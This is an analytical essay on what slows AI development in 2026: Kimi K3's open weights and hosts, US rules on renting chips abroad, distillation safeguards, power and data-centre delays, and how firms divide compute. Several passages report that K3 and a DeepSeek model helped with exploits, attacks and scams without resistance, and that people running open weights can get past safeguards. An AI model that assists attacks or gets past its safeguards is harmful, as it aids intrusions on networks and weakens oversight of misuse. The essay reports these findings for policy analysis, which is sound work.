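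Several of the hosts are American. Baseten received the weights early so it could offer K3 from the first day (Baseten, *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*). By 30 July, Microsoft cloud customers could use K3 through Fireworks AI, another American host (TechNode, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). Together AI and DeepInfra also offer Kimi models. So a Chinese model now runs in the data centres of American companies, which can buy the chips that Moonshot can't.

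Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. He thinks the chip shortage makes this strategy more attractive to Chinese developers but doesn't fully explain it. Earlier releases support his view. Moonshot published its K2 model in July 2025, a year before the rush for K3, and Meta, which had no export controls to get around, published the weights of its Llama model in 2023. Publishing also spreads a company's influence, which helps a young firm with less money than OpenAI or Google.

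K3's licence suggests that Moonshot hopes to earn money from the largest hosts, even though they run the model on their own chips. Under the K2 licence, the makers of very large products only had to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, must reach an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

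Running K3 privately takes a lot of hardware. The weights fill 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips, according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*. Fireworks calls this impractical for most engineering teams, though it makes its money from those who don't try. The cost is easy to estimate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a November rent of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 chip, so a cluster would cost:

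64 × $7.19 = about $460 an hour, or $77,000 a week

That cost would deter a hobbyist, but a criminal group that expected to extort millions from a company could afford it, if it could find someone to rent it the chips.

### Safeguards on a model nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded K3, neither Moonshot nor any government can withdraw it the way the United States withdrew Fable 5 in June. How much this matters depends on what K3 can do and on how well Moonshot's safeguards worked to begin with.

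The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's hacking ability. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get from a known flaw to a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never got the target to run code of its choosing. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a separate test, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once, which doesn't show how often it could succeed. CAISI describes the results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests.

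These scores reflect the American models' full ability, because the testers switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter. K3 helped the testers develop exploits and carry out attacks without any resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A weaker model that always helps may be more useful to somebody who wants to break into a network than a stronger one that usually refuses.

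K3 isn't unusual among Chinese models in this respect. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* reports that one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. The article argues for weakening China's AI developers, but these findings are CAISI's own. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however strong they are.

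K3's safeguards blocked so little that publishing the weights didn't remove much of the protection they gave. The bigger loss is probably in monitoring. A developer that serves every user can notice the same attacker returning under different names, or many accounts working on the same target. At least seven hosts serve K3, and each sees only its own customers. Responsibility can become unclear even within one service. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *FW-Kimi-K3*, warns customers that their data will leave Microsoft's systems for Fireworks and be handled under different rules.

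Hosting by American companies could also reduce the risk a little. These companies can add their own filters and ban customers, and they are subject to American courts, so a customer who moves to them from Moonshot's service may come under closer supervision. However, an attacker can choose a less strict host or, with a private cluster, run the model without one.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

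Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced Nvidia chips could legally rent them in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network isn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill to change the law in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate and the House had to pass a revised version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

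Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad on a large scale. Tencent arranged to use 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider, in contracts worth $1.2 billion, and INF Tech rented 2,300 through a data centre in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

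A new rule, in force since 19 November, narrows that path by regulating the supply of chips to data centres. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips needs a US licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to or for companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive.

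The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to:

12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 H100s

For the newer B200, the limit is about 330 chips. Tencent's contracts were for about 45 times as many. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives nearly the same limits, 750 and 330 chips. The limit counts the chips available to a customer, however they are used, unlike the training-compute thresholds in some AI laws.

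The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so it should restrict training more than serving. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas customers' requests can be processed separately. Five of the 64-chip clusters recommended for K3 would fit under the limit. A Chinese developer could perhaps serve customers from many small, separate sites, although sites that balance workloads between them count as linked. Cautious data-centre operators may also refuse all Chinese customers to avoid legal trouble.

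The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many buyers based in the United States. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia had begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for a B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November. Where data centres make this switch, the chips are used as much as before. An American host could presumably rent some of them to run Kimi K3.

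Enforcement will be difficult because a tenant can conceal its identity by using a middleman. The New York Times found that a firm called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre, according to The Business Times. The phrase "to or for" seems intended to cover such cases, but the main licence requirement applies only if the supplier knows about the arrangement. The rule could still change, since BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

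The stated purpose of BIS (2026) is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. The announcement doesn't mention unsafe models or missing safeguards. Any delay to the release of dangerous open-weight models is therefore a side effect, even though the shortage is deliberate.

### What is delaying GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.AI was late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that Moonshot expected its releases to slow. Z.AI had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and thought the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027 rather than around January.

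The new rule can't have caused much of Z.AI's delay so far. It took effect more than halfway through the month, and data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

Distillation saves compute because a model trained on a rival's answers can imitate good solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at detecting and blocking it. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot responded by distilling Google and Meta models, so safeguards at two companies don't prevent distillation while others sell comparable models.

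| | Safeguards against distillation | The rule on remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | OpenAI and Anthropic | US Commerce Department |
| What it makes scarce | Good answers to train on | Chips for training, and to a lesser extent for serving |
| Effect by late November 2026 | Helped to delay GLM-5.5 beyond November | Probably small |
| Expected effect | Developers turn to less protected models or train more by themselves | GLM-5.5 may slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later; Kimi K4 may slip to mid-2027 |

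The effects of US chip controls will become harder to separate from the effects of measures that stop developers from copying a rival model's answers. A Chinese developer that can't copy those answers has to do more training of its own, which takes more chips, and the controls make those chips harder to get. Either measure alone would probably cause a shorter delay than both together.

The forecasts come from unnamed insiders, who may have reasons to exaggerate. A company that is behind schedule can blame the US government, and one that wants the rule softened has until January to show that the rule is harmful. But Tencent also announced in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), and a listed company has less freedom to invent delays. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames the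 chip controls for the wider slowdown.

If the forecasts are right, this delay would be more useful than the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would last six months or more instead of a few weeks, and nobody could avoid it by buying a more expensive plan. It would also affect models whose weights are likely to be published and could not then be recalled. K3 came out about three months after GPT-5.5, which it generally beats on Moonshot's benchmarks. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap between Chinese models and their competitors may reach nine months. Those extra months would give software makers time to fix flaws before anyone could use an open-weight model to exploit them.

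The delay wouldn't affect models already published, such as K3, which will remain available and which users can improve with further training. Other developers can publish strong models in the meantime. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released an open-weight model called Inkling two days before K3. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that new open models might come from large companies rather than from Alibaba or Moonshot.

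### Chips inside China

If Moonshot would need 12 months instead of six to develop a similar model without foreign data centres, and if compute limits the pace, then about half of the compute it uses for this work comes from abroad. The share could be higher, since Moonshot's forecast was 12 months or more.

Chinese chipmakers can't easily replace that half. According to Shen, the industry is still trying to catch up while the United States restricts its access to chipmaking equipment. The December 2024 controls also cut off its supply of foreign high-bandwidth memory. EconoTimes reports that Alibaba expects its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, which suggests that its managers don't expect a quick solution.

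The US government has also eased its controls by adopting a policy of licensing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, this gives Chinese developers more high-end chips than they would otherwise have and improves their ability to build frontier models. The more H200s they can buy, the less losing access to rented chips will slow them.

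### Did scarcity make Chinese AI more efficient?

Some people in the industry argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use limited compute more efficiently. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company knew it couldn't simply add compute. "That forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency," she said, quoted in Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

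K3's design fits her account. Moonshot divided much of the model into 896 parts, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. K3 therefore uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token. Using them all would take roughly 27 times as much arithmetic. Moonshot also changed how K3 relates tokens to one another, which reduces the computation needed to process long prompts.

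On 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. Because Z.AI couldn't finish its larger model, it had a reason to get more out of a smaller one.

Yet Chinese developers benefited from Nvidia chips and distillation as well as efficient designs. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of K3, according to KIberblick, so K3 is poor evidence of what a company can do without such chips. Distillation also saved money, and Reuters' sources describe a slowdown now that it has become harder. Some of the apparent efficiency came from compute that OpenAI and Anthropic had already used to train the models that Chinese developers copied. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also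 be why K3 trails American models at exploiting flaws. This would make sense if the American models' safeguards stopped them from producing attacks that K3 could have learned from.

Efficient design predates the controls. Google's researchers published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, five years before the United States restricted chip sales. American companies, which had far more chips, also made their models much cheaper to run, as OpenAI's prices showed after GPT-4. Supporting the claim would require evidence that Chinese developers' efficiency improved faster than American developers' after October 2022, and by more than distillation can explain. Zhang's statement shows what Moonshot's managers thought they were responding to, but not what they would have done with more chips. When Moonshot got access to more chips, it built a model almost three times as large.

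Scarcity probably pushed Chinese research towards efficiency, but the gains haven't made up for the missing chips, since Moonshot expects its next model to take twice as long after losing its overseas compute.

Even a modest gain in efficiency matters for safety because it reduces the hardware needed to run a capable model. If Z.AI stored GLM-5.4 as compactly as Moonshot stores K3, its parameters would take up about 420 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold the whole model. If Z.AI publishes the weights, as it did with GLM-5.2, and the model is as good as the company says, people could privately run something close to K3 on an eighth as many chips as K3 needs.

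## Electricity and building sites: projects delayed and the ways around the delay

In 2025 a lack of electricity and buildings limited how much AI Microsoft could run, whereas Chinese developers have too few chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that it couldn't plug in, and that this was his problem at the time. More chips wouldn't have helped Microsoft run more AI because it lacked "warm shells", empty data centre buildings that already have power.

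### Why power arrives late

The United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to get it to them, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). A developer who wants grid power has to wait in a queue while the grid operator studies whether the local lines can carry the extra load. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that a connection now takes seven to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

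Speculators make the queues longer. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the highest demand Texas has ever had. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 311 gigawatts of that demand will never exist. A Texas law now requires developers to prove that they control a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative requests have slowed.

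Equipment is slow to arrive too. According to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, the wait for large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, has grown from months to years, and the turbine maker GE Vernova has orders running into 2028 to 2030. One small transformer part takes three to five years to get, which holds up the rest of the high-voltage equipment. New factories won't help soon. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

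Buyers can hold a place in these queues by paying a deposit, commonly 10 to 15 percent for on-site power systems, which favours companies with plenty of cash. A turbine shortage is therefore likely to hurt a small newcomer before it hurts Microsoft or Google, although the big companies run the most capable models.

### How much of the 2026 capacity slipped

Early in 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate counted 140 large data centres due to open worldwide that year, with a combined capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. Latitude Media (2026) reported that Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent to be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and up to 11 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). For the United States alone, Sightline counted about 12 gigawatts planned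 and 5 under construction. Several news outlets turned these figures into a claim that companies had cancelled or delayed half of the year's American data centres.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is badly wrong. They conclude from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. They also argue that many of the missing projects were never realistic. For instance, a developer called Energy Abundance promised 300 megawatts in 2026 at a site named Data City, where the images show no construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for data centres that the big cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for space that developers build and rent out.

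Neither forecast can be fully checked until the year ends, and the two measure delay differently. Sightline compares construction with what developers announced, while SemiAnalysis compares its latest forecast with its earlier one, which already allowed for slow grids and late equipment. A stable forecast means that few unexpected delays appeared, but companies might still have built much more if power had been easy to get. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors, so it has a reason to disparage other forecasts. But it supports its argument with filings and photographs of particular sites, and its account is more convincing for the United States.

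Even Sightline's worst case leaves room for growth. If half of the 16 gigawatts is late, the other 8 still exceed the nearly 6 that opened in 2025, which was a record year. We can also turn the shortfall into a rough delay. The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and their power needs have been doubling roughly every year. Suppose that all 16 gigawatts were for AI. With every project on time, the total would have reached 46 gigawatts, and with half of them late it would reach 38. The delay is then:

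ln(46/38) / ln(2) = 0.28 years, or a little over three months

The newest chips do more work per watt, so the shortfall in compute would be somewhat larger than the shortfall in power.

Some individual projects slipped much further. The cloud company Nebius was due to get the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data centre within four months. It took 10 or 11 months because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than putting up the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that this is still very fast for the industry.

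Oracle had more trouble powering its campus in New Mexico, which is part of Stargate, a group of data centre projects led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The original plan was to use two separate gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, because stricter rules apply above that level. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators also received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the gas turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

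But the fuel cells also run on gas, and the campus had no pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let one cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review that required a study of other routes, though the pipeline company said there were none. Oracle told investors in June that customers would get the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029.

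That would be a delay of about two years, long enough to matter for safety if OpenAI depended on the site, but it doesn't. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted 0.3 gigawatts running at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites under construction. OpenAI could still release a new model on the chips it has elsewhere, though it would have fewer chips to serve its users.

### Cheap electricity and expensive waiting

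Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, is that energy costs little compared with hardware. A company that can pay for the chips can probably also pay for power, even at a high price.

The Memphis data centre Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024, is a good test of this claim. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $12.9 billion and that its computing equipment can draw 340 megawatts. Assume that the site lasts five years, uses 400 megawatts including cooling, and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. These three figures are invented but plausible. The yearly costs are:

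buildings and chips: $12.9 billion / 5 = $2.58 billion

electricity: 400,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = $280 million

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 10 percent, far less than the cost of waiting. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 340 megawatts would earn $280 million to $340 million a month, so a one-month delay would lose at least as much revenue as a year's electricity costs.

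Epoch AI's argument is stronger on whether companies will get power than on when they will get it. Microsoft could afford electricity in 2025, but a company can't buy a finished building with a grid connection if none is for sale. Power prices can also affect where companies build. For example, OpenAI paused a project in the United Kingdom over energy costs. The pause is weak evidence about how much OpenAI will build in total, because it can send the chips to a country with cheaper power.

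Data centres might also get connected sooner if they agreed to use less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky writes that the American grid could have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25 percent in this way. That cut is equivalent to switching them off completely for 22 hours a year. He adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

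### Colossus 1: 122 days and 35 turbines

xAI brought 140 megawatts online in Memphis in 122 days. It saved time by converting an existing warehouse, and it brought in gas turbines to generate power on the site.

Residents had reported the turbines by 1 August 2024, and the county health department had no record of a permit for them, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county granted it on 2 July. The permitted turbines were to include equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, the Tri-State Defender reported. The centre, quoted in E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, says xAI had installed 35 turbines by then. Two weeks later the centre appealed against the permit on behalf of the civil rights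 organisation NAACP (2025) and a local environmental group.

Based on these dates, xAI probably gained months rather than years by not waiting for the permit. The county took about six months to decide. If xAI had applied on the first day of its four-month building project and waited for the answer, it would have started about two months later. It may have saved more than two months, since turbines with pollution controls might have been harder to find. By Cleanview's estimate, two months of 140 megawatts are worth $230 million to $280 million in revenue.

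The evidence on pollution is mixed. In an analysis for *TIME*, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. A study for the city found no elevated pollution near the site, though the law centre objected that it hadn't measured ozone, according to the Memphis television station WREG. Both studies could be right if pollution varied with the wind and the load on the turbines.

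According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before it rented Colossus 1 in May 2026. Anthropic could almost certainly have rented the same chips if xAI had spent two more months on its permit in 2024. By hurrying, xAI got a head start in training Grok, but this doesn't seem to have increased the amount of AI in use by 2026.

### Colossus 2 and its neighbours

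xAI did much the same for its next data centre, on a larger scale. Colossus 2 is in Memphis too, but most of its turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports that the grid couldn't supply enough power in time, and that Mississippi allowed portable turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. By July 2026 state regulators counted 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Oracle, meanwhile, had failed to get two gas plants past regulators in New Mexico. How long a power shortage lasts can depend on which state a company picks.

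The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that the company built and ran 27 turbines without the permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security, and a Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. Stan (2026) reported on 1 November, in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, that she had also rejected xAI's own request. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

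The government's argument weakens the hope that power shortages will hold back dangerous models. More capable models are more useful to the military, which strengthens the case for letting their developers skip the queue. The turbines at Southaven kept running during the dispute, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre.

The turbines also affect the people who live nearby. Taylor Logsdon told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake at night. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but it does little to muffle the turbines. Logsdon's husband earns $21 an hour, their mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. Waiting two months for a permit would have cost xAI revenue but could have spared its neighbours some of the exhaust.

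Data centres may also raise other people's electricity bills, but the evidence conflicts. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's estimate that data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76 percent rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in a single year. Yet between 2020 and 2025, retail prices in states with many data centres, such as Virginia, often rose by less than the national average. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more customers, but one that has to build new lines may pass the expense on to all its customers.

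### What voters stopped on 3 November

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one of the measures. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven, together about two-thirds of the total. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

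Trapnell writes that voters were worried about water, noise, land and pressure on local grids. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses anger over utility costs and pollution. None of these concerns depends on what the chips are used for. A town's ban on large data centres applies whether they host a video archive or a frontier model, so any effect on dangerous AI is a by-product.

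In Ohio, Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned data centres altogether, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Colossus 1 has about 220,000 chips, which draw roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, so a 25-megawatt site could run up to about 16,000 similar chips. That is far too few to compete with the largest training sites but plenty for serving customers.

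Earlier restrictions had little effect on construction. By April 2026, politicians in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centres, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted them. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centres in the places with bans and no projects there beyond an early stage. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the whole state.

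November's votes could matter more. Ohio already has over 200 data centres and ranks fifth among the states for new projects, and 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban in an October poll. Texas has more at stake because of Abilene and the huge queue for connections to its grid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called on her predecessor to impose a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. SemiAnalysis, which had been dismissive of moratoria in June, cut its 2028 forecast partly because of the elections.

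Developers had already become more cautious before the vote. They planned 36 gigawatts of new American data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 19 percent less than in the previous quarter, according to Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1*. But total planned capacity had reached 331 gigawatts. By Sightline's count, less than 6 gigawatts opened worldwide in 2025, so developers could abandon most of their plans and still have years of building left.

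### Where blocked projects go

A developer who expects to lose a vote often withdraws first, so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. It then tries a friendlier county, changes the design, or picks land that needs fewer approvals. Large companies buy land in several places for this reason. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely kills a well-funded project, though it can add months of hearings and permits.

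| Project or measure | Obstacle | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | Late equipment and slow installation | Delayed by six or seven months |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Air permits, a pipeline and local opposition | Delayed, probably to 2029 |
| xAI, Memphis | Too little grid power in time | Built quickly with gas turbines |
| OpenAI, United Kingdom | Energy costs | Paused |
| Moratoria in four Indiana counties | Ban on new projects | No advanced project affected |
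| Bans in nine Ohio towns | Ban on all or large data centres | Future projects have to go elsewhere |

A data centre that only trains models can go almost anywhere with power, while many that serve customers need to be near those customers and the main internet cables. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* finds that training projects are looking for places that can supply power sooner. Louisiana and Mississippi, which hosted no data centres in its figures, have attracted projects of several gigawatts. Local limits may therefore slow everyday services more than the training of the next, more capable model.

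Companies can also divide a training run among several sites. Ostrovsky expects that training a frontier model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can generate. He thinks developers would respond by connecting several data centres with fibre-optic cable. Each could then be small enough for its local grid, and a ban in one county would remove only part of the total capacity.

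Running a published model for harmful purposes takes very little electricity. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would draw about 100 kilowatts if each used as much power as a chip in Colossus 1, and somewhat more if they were newer. One hundred kilowatts is less than 0.5% of what Conneaut or Sunbury still allows a single data centre to use.

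## Who gets the chips inside a company: customers, research or safety work

When Microsoft installs new chips in a building that has power, they go first to its own AI assistants, such as M365 Copilot for office work and GitHub Copilot for programmers. Research and development comes next, and Azure, the cloud service that rents computing power to other companies, gets "the remainder". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, described this order to investors on 28 January 2026, according to the company's published transcript.

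Azure grew by 39 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and demand still exceeded supply. Hood said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the AI chips that Microsoft switched on in the second half of the year. She didn't say how far over, but for a business of Azure's size growing at around 40 percent, each extra percentage point adds about $160 million a quarter. This estimate uses revenue of about $22.4 billion for the September quarter of 2025, calculated from the $33.2 billion and 48 percent growth that *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports for the same quarter of 2026.

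### What a chip costs once it is paid for

Microsoft gave up that revenue to use the chips elsewhere. The lost revenue is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. Marginal cost, by contrast, is the extra expense of producing one more unit. For a chip that a company already owns, the marginal cost is little more than the electricity, so opportunity cost matters more, as Stratechery argues.

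When a company uses its own chips for research, it gives up the rent it could have charged for them. At the rents on Ornn's index, using 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours, would have cost a company $153,000 in lost rent in early September 2026 and $214,000 in early December. A shortage raises this cost for every use of a chip, and a company will first cut back the uses it values least.

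Companies value the same uses of chips differently. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that winning a Copilot customer matters as much as winning an Azure customer, and that he didn't want to maximise just one business. Nvidia makes its money by selling chips, so its own researchers have to wait. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, who leads one of Nvidia's research groups, said his team's main complaint was that they wanted more GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would tell him, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Catanzaro's team got more resources once colleagues began to see its open-weight Nemotron models as important to Nvidia's future.

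### How AI developers divide their compute

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need chips both to serve customers and to build the models they hope to sell next year. Goldman reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating GPUs there "pain and suffering". Heim told Scientific American that, according to recent reports, about 60 percent of these companies' compute went to research and development.

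Anthropic seems to devote at least as high a share of its compute to research and development. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Those six months include the whole period when Anthropic tightened its subscribers' limits at peak hours.

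So Anthropic was short of chips for customers partly because it had assigned most of its chips to something else. If a third of its compute served customers, moving a sixth of the rest would have raised serving capacity by a third:

(1/6 × 2/3) / (1/3) = 1/3

Moving chips from training to serving customers might have been enough to avoid the peak-hour limits, but we don't know how large the shortfall was. It would also have had drawbacks, because some chips suit training better than serving, and interrupting a large training run wastes time. Customer demand rises when people are awake, as Heim points out, while training runs around the clock. Companies can use chips bought for the busiest hours for research at night, when they would otherwise sit idle.

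Spending on research can grow very fast even while customers face a shortage. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If research keeps the same share of a budget that quadruples each year, spending on research quadruples too. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year.

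### Models that only the staff can use

Companies also decide who gets their best models. A model that takes too much compute to offer to millions of people may still be practical for a few thousand employees. At Meta, the average employee used about 700 million tokens in a month. If an AI company had 5,000 technical staff who each used ten times that much, together they would use 35 trillion tokens a month. OpenAI's service for software developers handles about 650 trillion a month. If the models were the same size, the staff would need about 5 percent as much compute as that service. If the in-house model took five times as much compute per token, they would need about 27 percent as much.

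During a shortage, a company could easily have enough chips to give a new model to its own researchers but too few for a general release. The model would speed up work on its successor, which the company might also keep in-house for a while. With each new model, the gap between what staff and customers can use would grow. Regulators and outside researchers would also know less about the newest models, because they learn a great deal about a model by using it. A shortage could therefore slow public deployment while concentrating the most capable models on AI research, which some safety researchers consider the riskiest use.

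Parts of this have already happened. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, and Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models than it could offer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows how much outsiders can miss. From Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much clearer and raises the estimated new rate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier one.

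### What METR found at Anthropic

The higher estimate comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

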